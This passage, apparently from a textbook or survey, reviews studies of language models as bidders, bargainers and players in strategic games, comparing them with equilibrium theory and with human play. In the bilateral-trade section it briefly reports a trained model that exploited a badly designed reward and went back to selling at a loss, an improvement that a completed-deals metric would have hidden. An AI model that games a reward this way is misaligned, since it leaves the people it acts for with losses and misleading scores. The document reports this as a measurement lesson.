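With four bidders, the figure falls to 41.25. A bidder who ignores this and bids as though the rights were worth 50 tends to overpay, a problem known as the *winner's curse*.

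In 2005, the economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin introduced *cursed equilibrium* to describe players who make this mistake. Such players correctly predict how often others take each action, but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. A fully cursed Ruth knows that Omar will outbid her half the time. She thinks this has nothing to do with the value of the rights, so she still expects them to be worth 50 if she wins. The degree of neglect ranges from 0, which is ordinary Bayesian Nash equilibrium, to 1, which is full cursedness. At 0.5, Ruth would expect 47.5.

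A tester can therefore ask an agent what the rights would be worth, on average, if it won. An answer of 50 reflects an error in reasoning about other players' information. If the agent answers 45 and bids too much anyway, it has some other problem, such as placing value on winning itself.

### Models as bidders

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares five models' bids with theoretical and human bids in seven kinds of auction. The latest version dates from September 2026, though the models are older. Three copies of the same model bid against one another. The table gives the average distance between actual and theoretical bids, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid.

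| Bidders | First-price, private values | Second-price, private values | First-price, common value | Second-price, common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8 | 5.6 | 47.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 8.7 | 60.0 | 40.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1 | 9.7 | 54.1 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1 | 3.0 | 59.5 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1 | 0.2 | 30.2 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2 | 54.9 | 53.7 | 32.3 |

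(The common-value figures use a different scale, so they are comparable only with each other. The human figures are reconstructions from published summaries, because the original bids were rarely available.)

The standard for a first-price auction with private values is the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each of three bidders offers two-thirds of their value. People mostly bid more than this, and so did GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Bidding more isn't necessarily an error, because the equilibrium is calculated for bidders who care only about their average profit. A bidder who dislikes risk would give up some profit for a better chance of winning.

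Mistakes are easier to identify in the *second-price auction*, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A player's own bid determines whether they win but not what they pay, so with private values, bidding one's true value is best whatever the others do and however one feels about risk. In the human experiment, 67 per cent of bids were above the bidder's value. By contrast, 81 per cent of GPT-4o's bids that were more than 2 per cent off were too low, as were all such bids by Gemini. Bidding too low in this auction never lowers the price the winner pays and sometimes loses an item worth having. The models may have carried over a strategy that makes sense in first-price auctions.

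In an *ascending clock auction*, the price rises step by step until only one bidder remains. The best strategy is again to stay in until the price reaches one's value, and people find this easier to follow than the sealed-bid version. In auctions where bidders' values were related, GPT-4o's average error fell from 10.7 per cent in the sealed-bid version to 0.8 per cent in the clock version. GPT-5-mini stated the correct strategy but never completed the step-by-step procedure, so it has no score.

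Shah and colleagues also described the sealed-bid auction as a clock that would remove each bidder at the price they submitted. The rules and the correct bid stayed the same, so any effect on bids came from the wording. GPT-4o's error fell from 11.8 to 6.2 per cent and Claude's from 8.1 to 7.1, but Gemini's rose from 5.0 to 9.3.

All five models did worse in first-price than in second-price common-value auctions, as people do. With four bidders in the first-price version, winning GPT-4o bidders lost an average of 2.54 on an item worth between 20 and 29. With seven bidders, the average loss was 5.55, and no winner made a profit. In the second-price version, winners gained 1.30 on average with four bidders and lost 2.83 with seven. The winner's curse would produce losses that grow with the number of bidders.

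GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly when it knew its own value, but made large errors when it had to consider what winning implied about the item's value. Cursed equilibrium would explain this, though the study didn't fit that model to the bids or ask the language models what they expected an item to be worth if they won.

The match with human bidders was closer for the relative difficulty of auction formats than for individual bids. In eight of ten pairwise comparisons among five private-value formats, GPT-4o made larger errors in the same format as the human bidders did. GPT-5-mini's errors were too small to rank, and Llama's order was the reverse of the human one. A further test imitated eBay, where bidders often wait until the last moment. GPT-4o placed the decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed end, but in only 2 of 30 when a late bid could extend the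 auction. Real online auctions show the same pattern, but the test had no computed equilibrium, so we can't tell whether the timing was optimal.

### Why some good deals fail

Even skilled agents can't always reach a worthwhile deal when they bargain with hidden information. Suppose Ruth now has a bicycle that both players know is sound. She knows the lowest price she would accept, and Omar knows the highest price he would pay, but neither knows the other's price. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can then guarantee a sale whenever Omar values the bicycle more than Ruth does. The theorem applies when each player follows their own interests, either can refuse to take part and no outsider contributes money. The two prices must also be drawn independently from continuous distributions whose ranges overlap, so that the players can't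 be sure in advance whether a deal is worthwhile.

To see why, suppose each limit is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Both players write down a price, and if Omar's is at least as high as Ruth's, they trade at the midpoint. If both wrote their true limits, every worthwhile deal would happen. But Ruth would then gain by writing a slightly higher price, since she would get more from most deals and lose only those that would have gained her little. Omar would gain by writing a slightly lower price for the same reason. In the best-known equilibrium, Omar writes ⅔ of his limit plus 1/12, and Ruth writes ⅔ of hers plus ¼. If his limit is 0.6 and hers is 0.4, he offers 0.483, she asks for 0.517, and they miss a deal worth 0.2 to them in total.

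In this equilibrium, they trade only when the gain is at least ¼. They achieve about 84 per cent (27/32) of the possible gains, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better for these ranges. Two agents can therefore miss some worthwhile deals without either making a mistake. If they complete nearly all of them, at least one has probably been more open or generous than self-interest requires.

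### Haggling over prices

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, had five models buy and sell 600 products, with each model playing both roles against every model, for a total of 15,000 negotiations of up to ten rounds. The models could exchange any messages they liked but made binding offers through separate commands, so it was always clear whether a price was an offer. In a third of the cases, the seller's minimum price was above the buyer's maximum, so the right result was no deal.

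Bargaining over several rounds usually has many equilibria. The study measures how often models accept a deal at a loss, how many worthwhile deals they complete and how they divide the gains, and does not use an equilibrium as its reference.

| | Share of gains as buyer | Deals completed as buyer | Share of gains as seller | Deals completed as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
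| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then came down quickly. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and got the smallest share and the fewest deals.

Accepting a loss is an error whatever a model believes about its opponent. Buyers almost never accepted one, but GPT-4.1 sold at a loss to o3 in 11.5 per cent of negotiations where no worthwhile deal existed. It is harder to judge whether a model that gets only a small share of the gains has made an error. The models had instructions to get as much as they could, so a generous buyer failed to follow them, but another user might want an agent that offers fair prices.

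A higher rate of completed deals is also better for the pair without being evidence that both played well. More than half of the product catalogue came from Craigslist, and Bergemann and colleagues give the rule they used to draw price limits for those items. If both sides knew the rule, self-interested players could complete at most about 89 per cent of the worthwhile deals, by the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. The missing deals would be the least valuable, so the players would still achieve about 99 per cent of the possible gains. The models did not know the rule, so the comparison is loose, but o3's 98 per cent completion rate as a buyer suggests that its opponents often conceded more than they had to.

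The team then trained two small Qwen3 models, first by having them imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, and then by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. The two stages had opposite effects. When the 8-billion-parameter model was the buyer against GPT-4.1, its share of the gains rose from 22.4 to 40.8 per cent after imitation, then fell to 20.4 per cent after reinforcement learning. The 14-billion-parameter model completed 97.3 per cent of worthwhile deals as a seller before training, 49.3 per cent after imitation and 99.0 per cent after reinforcement learning.

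Bergemann and colleagues trace the reversal to the reward. Its profit component was zero whether the model walked away or accepted a loss, so the model had little reason to refuse a bad deal. When no worthwhile deal was available, the smaller model sold at a loss to GPT-4.1 in 4.0 per cent of cases before training, 0.5 per cent after imitation and 4.0 per cent again after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, which it had not trained with, the final figure was 6.5 per cent. A test that counted only completed deals would have shown an improvement.

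### Similar earnings from different behaviour

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same bargaining game to 216 people, to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and to programs that update by Bayes' rule. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value between 10 cents and a dollar for each of the other colours. The players take turns proposing swaps, with nine proposals in all.

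The Bayesian program keeps a probability for every combination of values the other players might have. It assumes that they accept any swap that gains them money, and it proposes the swap with the highest expected profit for itself. If the program plays as Ruth and Omar agrees to give her a blue chip for a green one, it rules out every value above 50 cents for his blue chips. The program's strategy is a best response to a simple model of the other players, not an equilibrium strategy, because it ignores that Omar might refuse a good offer to get a better one.

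The researchers found the game's equilibrium too complex to compute, so they used linear programming to find the largest total gain possible without leaving anyone worse off if all values were public. Because the values are private, players probably cannot reach that figure, and falling short of it is not in itself an error. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59 per cent of it and language-model agents up to 62 per cent. The Bayesian programs achieved between 74 and 80 per cent across the three versions of the game, so people and language models missed some attainable gains.

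People and GPT-4o earned similar amounts but bargained differently. People proposed swaps that divided the gains more evenly, but other people often turned them down. GPT-4o made cautious offers that left a lot for the other side, and its copies usually accepted. The Bayesian programs asked for much more and were often refused, but they earned the most. A test that measured only total earnings would have missed the difference between how GPT-4o and people bargain.

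An agent that refuses a profitable swap because it is unfair loses money, but that is a mistake only if the agent cares about nothing but money. GPT-4o's generosity is harder to interpret because every group contained only one kind of player. An agent that gives too much to copies of itself also receives too much from them, so the group's total doesn't show what the agent loses by being generous. Qian and colleagues would need mixed groups to find out whether GPT-4o stays generous towards a program that always asks for more, and how much it loses if it does.

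## Human play as the standard of comparison

People seldom play the equilibrium, but they depart from it in regular ways. In the guessing game from an earlier section, the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins, and in equilibrium everyone chooses 0. In experiments the economist Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, students' first guesses averaged 36.7. Two-thirds of that is about 24.5, so a player who chose 30 would have beaten both a player who chose 0 and one who copied the average. To win, an agent would have had to forecast the students' guesses and work out the best reply. Economists have three main models for making such forecasts.

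### Three models of human play

The *level-k model* uses finite levels like those of interactive POMDPs. In this game, a level-0 player picks a number at random, which gives an average of 50, and a player at each higher level expects everyone else to be exactly one level lower. In a group large enough for one guess to have little effect on the average, the best guess at level k is

lₖ = ⅔ × lₖ₋₁ = 50 × (⅔)ᵏ.

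It is odd for a level-2 player to believe that nobody else is at level 0. The *cognitive hierarchy model*, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, lets each player expect a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of people who reason k steps follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τᵏ / k!,

where τ is the average number of steps. A player who reasons k steps knows the relative sizes of the groups below but thinks that nobody reasons as far as k. According to Lee and Kader (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, τ is typically about 1.5 for people. A two-step player then expects 40 per cent of the others to reason zero steps and 60 per cent to reason one, and so guesses ⅔ × (0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3) = 26.7.

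| Steps of reasoning | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| No limit | 0 | 22.3 |

With τ at 1.5, the cognitive hierarchy model predicts an average guess of 33.5, fairly close to the average of 36.7 that Nagel observed. Even a player who could reason forever would guess about 22 under this model, because most of the others stop reasoning early.

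The third model concerns mistakes. In *quantal response*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, players choose better actions more often but not always, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The probability of action a is

P(a) = exp(λ × U(a)) / Σ exp(λ × U(b)),

where U is the expected payoff and the sum runs over every available action b. If λ is 0, the player chooses at random, and as λ grows, the player comes closer to always choosing the best response.

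For example, when Omar faces a bet in the first card game and Ruth bluffs with a quarter of her low cards, calling loses him 1.2 coins on average and folding loses 1. He calls 45 per cent of the time with λ at 1 and 38 per cent with λ at 2.5. If she never bluffs, calling loses him 2 coins, and he calls 27 per cent of the time with λ at 1 and 8 per cent with λ at 2.5.

In a *quantal response equilibrium*, everyone makes mistakes of this kind and correctly expects the others to make them too. Its predictions can be far from Nash equilibrium. In the matching game with an adjustable prize from the section on poker, Ruth's Nash strategy is to play Top half the time, however large her prize for it. In the quantal response equilibrium with a prize of 8 and λ at 1, she plays Top 84 per cent of the time. The larger prize attracts her to Top, and Omar responds too imprecisely to punish her fully for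 playing it so often.

In 2001 Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt reported an experiment in which people played this game once, with each payoff point worth 40 cents. Of those in Ruth's position, 96 per cent chose Top. The language models that Foster tested chose Top at least 95 per cent of the time, which was a clear failure by the standard of equilibrium but normal by the standard of human play.

### How many steps people take

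A player who guesses 33 may be unable to reason any further, or may be able to but think that the others can't. People do adjust to their opponents. An experiment by Marina Agranov and colleagues found that they choose lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates.

Terri Kneeland's *ring games*, published in 2015, make it easier to measure depth of reasoning. Four players form a ring, and each player's payoff depends on their own action and the next player's. The fourth player has one action that is best whatever anyone else does. Each person plays two versions of the game from every seat. The versions differ only in the fourth player's payoffs, which change that player's best action.

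A person in the third seat has the same payoffs in both versions, so they have a reason to change actions only if they expect the fourth player to respond to the new payoffs. A person in the second seat has a reason to change only if they expect the third player to reason this way, and the first seat adds one more level. More than 90 per cent of Kneeland's subjects chose the best action in the fourth seat. About 71 per cent responded correctly in both the fourth and third seats, 44 per cent in the fourth, third and second, and 22 per cent in all four.

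These levels correspond to the rounds of deletion in the section on belief hierarchies. Only about one person in five showed four rounds of reasoning, so an equilibrium that takes eleven rounds to reach, such as the answer for a count of ten in the email game, predicts human play poorly.

The spread of human guesses matters as much as their average. In Nagel's game, many people guess between about 22 and 33 and a smaller group guesses near 50 or above, so the mean of 36.7 falls between the two groups. An agent that always guessed 37 would nearly match that mean but would resemble few of the players.

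### When the opponent's reasoning is hidden

Rock-paper-scissors has no hidden cards or costs. In their test of the game, Sohail and colleagues made the opponent's way of reasoning the private information. Their computer opponents reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2, and a player had to work out which from 40 rounds of play.

Suppose you and your opponent have both been choosing rock lately. Your best reply is different for each level of opponent. A level-0 opponent tends to repeat its own recent moves, so it will probably choose rock again. A level-1 opponent expects you to repeat yours, so it chooses paper. A level-2 opponent expects you to counter its rock with paper, so it chooses scissors.

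The opponent's level is its type in Harsanyi's sense, so a player can use Bayes' rule to infer it, just as they would a hidden card. If the three levels are equally likely, and each makes its expected move 80 per cent of the time and each other move 10 per cent, then seeing paper (level 1's expected move) once raises the probability of level 1 from a third to 0.8.

Players gained one point for a win and lost one for a loss. People's average payoff per round fell by 0.03 points for each step up in the opponent's level. DeepSeek's fell by 0.23, while GPT-5's rose by 0.06. GPT-5 earned more than people did against every opponent.

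To find out whether players adapted their depth of reasoning, Sohail and colleagues used players' choices to fit a model that estimates what level a player thinks the opponent is at. They looked only at rounds where one level had an estimated probability above a half, which excluded 45 per cent of the data. In the remaining rounds, GPT-5 most often reasoned at the right depth, exactly one level above its opponent, against opponents at levels 0, 1 and 2. People did so reliably against level 0, only partly against level 1 and not at all against level 2.

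These results are good evidence that GPT-5 changed its play to suit the opponent, but weaker evidence about how. Nobody asked GPT-5 what it believed, and a rival model of learning fitted its choices better overall. Within each group, players who adapted correctly more often did not earn significantly more. The comparison with people also wasn't quite fair, because the prompt listed the last ten rounds for the language models, while people had to remember them and choose within three seconds.

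The other game was the *inspection game*, in which a human or a model played an employee who chose whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds. The employer was a program that tracked the employee's choices and accounted for what the employee would expect it to do. In some runs, the model had to predict the employer's choice before making its own. The table gives the average points per round.

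| Player | Ordinary prompt | Prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |
| People | about 27 | not tested |

Predicting the employer's choices helped every model that tried it, even those that predicted badly. GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance, DeepSeek's were no better and Gemini's were worse. The study's formulas and averages fit a game that pays 50 points for working when the employer inspects or shirking when it doesn't, and nothing otherwise. Tossing a coin would then earn 25 points a round on average, whatever the employer did. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek worked in only 1.4 per cent of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8 per cent, so the employer could easily anticipate them. Much of the gain probably came from no longer shirking in almost every round. If the payoffs are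 as inferred here, even people and GPT-5 scored only slightly more than they would have by tossing a coin.

People also departed from equilibrium in this game. The employee works half the time in equilibrium, but people and GPT-5 both worked in 34 per cent of rounds. A player who expects the employer to react to recent choices can gain by departing from equilibrium, and the model that best fitted their choices includes this kind of second-order reasoning.

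A best-fitting model can still fit badly. For DeepSeek with the ordinary prompt, the best-fitting model was a simple one that learns from its own rewards. When Sohail and colleagues simulated that model, it worked 66 per cent of the time, compared with DeepSeek's 1.4 per cent. The best-fitting model for GPT-5 reproduced how often GPT-5 worked and what it earned, but not how often it switched. A tester who fits human models to an agent should simulate them before concluding that the agent reasons as those models do.

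### Measuring models on a human scale

If people's choices give a typical λ, a tester can estimate an agent's λ and compare the two. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, made this comparison for seven language models. They took the human range, 1.0 to 2.5, from earlier experiments rather than testing people themselves.

In one of their games, a bluffing game, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides which claims to challenge. An unchallenged bluff earns the claimed number plus 2, and a caught bluff loses 4. The models' λ in this game ranged from 0.05 for GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.61 for GPT-4o-mini. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting in any single round but both do better if both cooperate, λ was about 0 for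 every model except Kimi K2, whose λ was 1.10.

Taken literally, these numbers mean that most of the models played almost at random. Pechon-Elkins and Chun doubt that they did, because by the last two rounds the models bluffed with 35 per cent of their low numbers, close to the target of 34 per cent. Near an equilibrium, all the actions a player mixes between have almost the same expected payoff, so the player's choices reveal little about λ.

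That explanation seems too generous. Over whole games, Claude Haiku bluffed with 73 per cent of its low numbers and GPT-4o-mini with 11 per cent, so an average near the target does not mean the individual models were near it. The target is also only an approximation. It assumes an opponent who challenges every claim of 5 or more. Against that opponent, every bluff to 6 would fail, so a rational player would never bluff.

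The prisoner's dilemma figures have a different problem. The calculation treats each round as a separate game, in which defecting always has the higher payoff. A model that cooperates in most rounds therefore appears to prefer the worse action and gets a λ of 0, the lowest value allowed. Pechon-Elkins and Chun link Kimi K2's higher λ to the reasoning needed to sustain cooperation, but that figure suggests that the model defected in most rounds.

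The human scale is uncertain too, because λ depends on the units of the payoffs. If Ruth and Omar counted their winnings in half-coins, every payoff would double and the λ fitted to the same behaviour would halve. A human λ from a game with payoffs in dollars therefore doesn't apply to a game with payoffs in points unless the tester rescales the payoffs. The tester would get a better comparison by having people play the same game and fitting λ to their choices as well.

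The prompt can matter more than any of this. When the researchers replaced the story around the bluffing game with a formal description, Claude Haiku's bluffing rate fell from 59 per cent to zero.

*Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) estimates depth and precision together. In its model of play, players differ in how many steps of reasoning they take, as in the cognitive hierarchy, and a player who takes k steps has a precision λ of γ × k. Players who take more steps therefore make fewer mistakes, and γ adjusts for how hard the game is. Among 22 language models, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did best in most of 13 games, but some smaller models matched them in others. Telling the models to reason step by step helped only some of them.

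### Fixed levels and common skills

GPT-5 seemed to change its depth of reasoning to suit the opponent, but smaller models may not. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model family from 2024, with up to 32 billion parameters. In the guessing game, each model's guesses clustered at one or two numbers. The largest model chose 44.4 at every temperature, which does not match any level in the table above. That number is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model may have started from the top of the range instead of the middle. Raising the temperature spread the guesses around the same number but did not produce the separate groups found among people.

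Teo's second game was a public goods game, in which four players choose how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot over ten rounds. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every player, so each player does best by keeping everything, but the group gains from contributions. Human contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens per round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size.

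Yet when told the others' average contribution, the largest model raised its own by 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for each extra token in that average, much as people do. During the game, though, it didn't revise its contributions as people do, and it kept contributing in the last round, when there was no future cooperation to protect. Mixing models with different settings brought the overall spread of choices closer to the human one, since the human spread comes partly from differences between individuals.

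Larger models can recognise a last round. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round. People in experiments usually cooperate between 10 and 20 per cent of the time in the last round, so Gemini cooperated less than people usually do and Claude cooperated more.

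As the title suggests, Affonso found that the models were much more alike in strategic skill than in cooperation. Their scores for coordination ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 and for strategic depth from 0.54 to 0.90, while their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, near the middle of that range. An average over many models could therefore look human even if no single model did. (A strategic depth of 0.54 and one of 0.90 are also far enough apart that "converge" is a generous word.)

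GPT-5-mini appears in both this study and the quantal-response study. It cooperated 6.3 per cent of the time in Affonso's data. Pechon-Elkins and Chun's estimate of 0 implies that it cooperated in at least about half of its rounds in their study, although the payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma were the same. Their players could exchange promises and did not know exactly when the game would end. Such a large difference is a good reason not to treat either number as a fixed trait of the model.

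The studies also disagree on whether models reason more or less deeply than people, but much of the disagreement is due to when the studies were run. Lee and Kader found in 2024 that five of their six models reasoned less deeply than people and only o1 reasoned more deeply. More capable models have since tended to play closer to equilibrium than people do. But a guess closer to the equilibrium of 0 would not necessarily have done better against the human opponents in Nagel's experiment.

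### Predicting people and following theory

A *normative* theory describes how a rational player should act, and a *descriptive* one describes how people do act. An agent can fit one well and the other poorly, and its training may favour the normative one. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) examined 120 pairs of open models in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. Each pair had a *base* model, trained only to predict text, and an *aligned* version, trained further to give answers that people approve of.

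The models read the record of a game up to the point where a person had to decide, but did not play themselves. The researchers took the probability that each model gave to a word such as "accept" or "reject" as its prediction. The score was the correlation between these predictions and what people had chosen.

| What people were doing | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and two-action games | 213 pairings | 22 pairings |
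| One-shot two-action games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The same reversal occurred within the repeated games. The aligned models predicted the first round of bargaining better in 61 pairings, against 32 for the base models, but from the second round on the base models were better in 82 pairings and the aligned models in only 4. In these later rounds people retaliate, return favours and respond to an opponent's record, and the aligned models predicted this behaviour less well. In one-shot games, human choices are fairly close to Nash equilibrium, and the aligned models' predictions were closer to it than the base models'.

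Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment training teaches models to expect the behaviour people endorse. The reversal supports this, since training that had only damaged the models would have made them worse at everything. But famous one-shot games appear often in textbooks, and the aligned models may just be better at recalling the textbook answer. The scores are also correlations, which measure only whether predictions rise and fall with people's choices. A model that always overestimated acceptance by 20 percentage points could still get a perfect score.

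Some researchers use language models as cheap substitutes for human subjects. If a tester used an aligned model this way to create a human reference, the results might be closer to game theory's predictions than to how people play. The agent being tested might then pass because it shared the model's bias.

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, more generally describes a person's choice as the theoretical answer plus a correction, δ, that comes from people's limited ability to compute. Teo argues that language models have no such correction in well-known games because they can recall the solution from their training data. Since δ is defined as whatever separates people from theory, only the claim about models can be false, and there is evidence against it. The prisoner's dilemma is among the best-known games, and its textbook answer is to defect, yet several models in Affonso's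 study cooperated about 70 per cent of the time.

An agent that will play against people needs to predict their choices and then choose the best reply, which can differ from both the equilibrium choice and the typical human one. In Nagel's guessing game, where the winner is the player closest to two-thirds of the average guess, the equilibrium guess is 0, people guess about 37 on average, and the best guess is about 24. A tester can score the agent's prediction and its reply separately.

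### Playing against a machine

The best guess changes again if the other players are language models, or if people think they are. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-player guessing game for a prize of £3, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude.

The students' average guess was 29 against other students and 23 against the models. The share who chose 0 rose from 4.2 to 15.3 per cent. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six wrote that the models could reason their way to it. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number, so that everyone would share the prize. This expectation is odd, since sharing a fixed prize doesn't increase the total, but it still makes 0 a sensible choice, because any other number loses if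 both opponents choose 0.

Practice may explain part of the change, because everyone faced the models last. When Barak and Costa-Gomes excluded the session in which the game against students came first, the difference in average guesses shrank to about four points and was no longer statistically significant. Choices of 0 were still three times as common against the models, but with only 54 students left, this evidence was not strong either.

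The students who expected the models to reason perfectly were wrong, because ChatGPT (version 3.5) and Claude 2 had both chosen 50. A student who chose 0 still won, as did anyone who chose a number below 50. With guesses of 0, 50 and 50, for example, the target is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Students who were badly mistaken about the models therefore won as easily as those who had guessed the models' choice. Newer models would be more likely to choose low numbers, so expecting perfect reasoning could now be right.

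Whether the opponent is a person or a program is another hidden fact, and players have beliefs about it even when the rules don't mention it. Sohail and colleagues told their human subjects that they were playing against a real person, although the opponent was a program. The people who played Shapira and colleagues' bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games did not know that their opponent was a language model. Both sets of records show how people treat opponents they take to be human, or at least have no particular reason to think are machines. They may be a poor standard for an agent that has been told it faces a program.

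Language models can make the same distinction, as o3 did in the guessing game. Testers should therefore tell people and agents the same thing about who their opponent is, and ask both what they expect that opponent to do.
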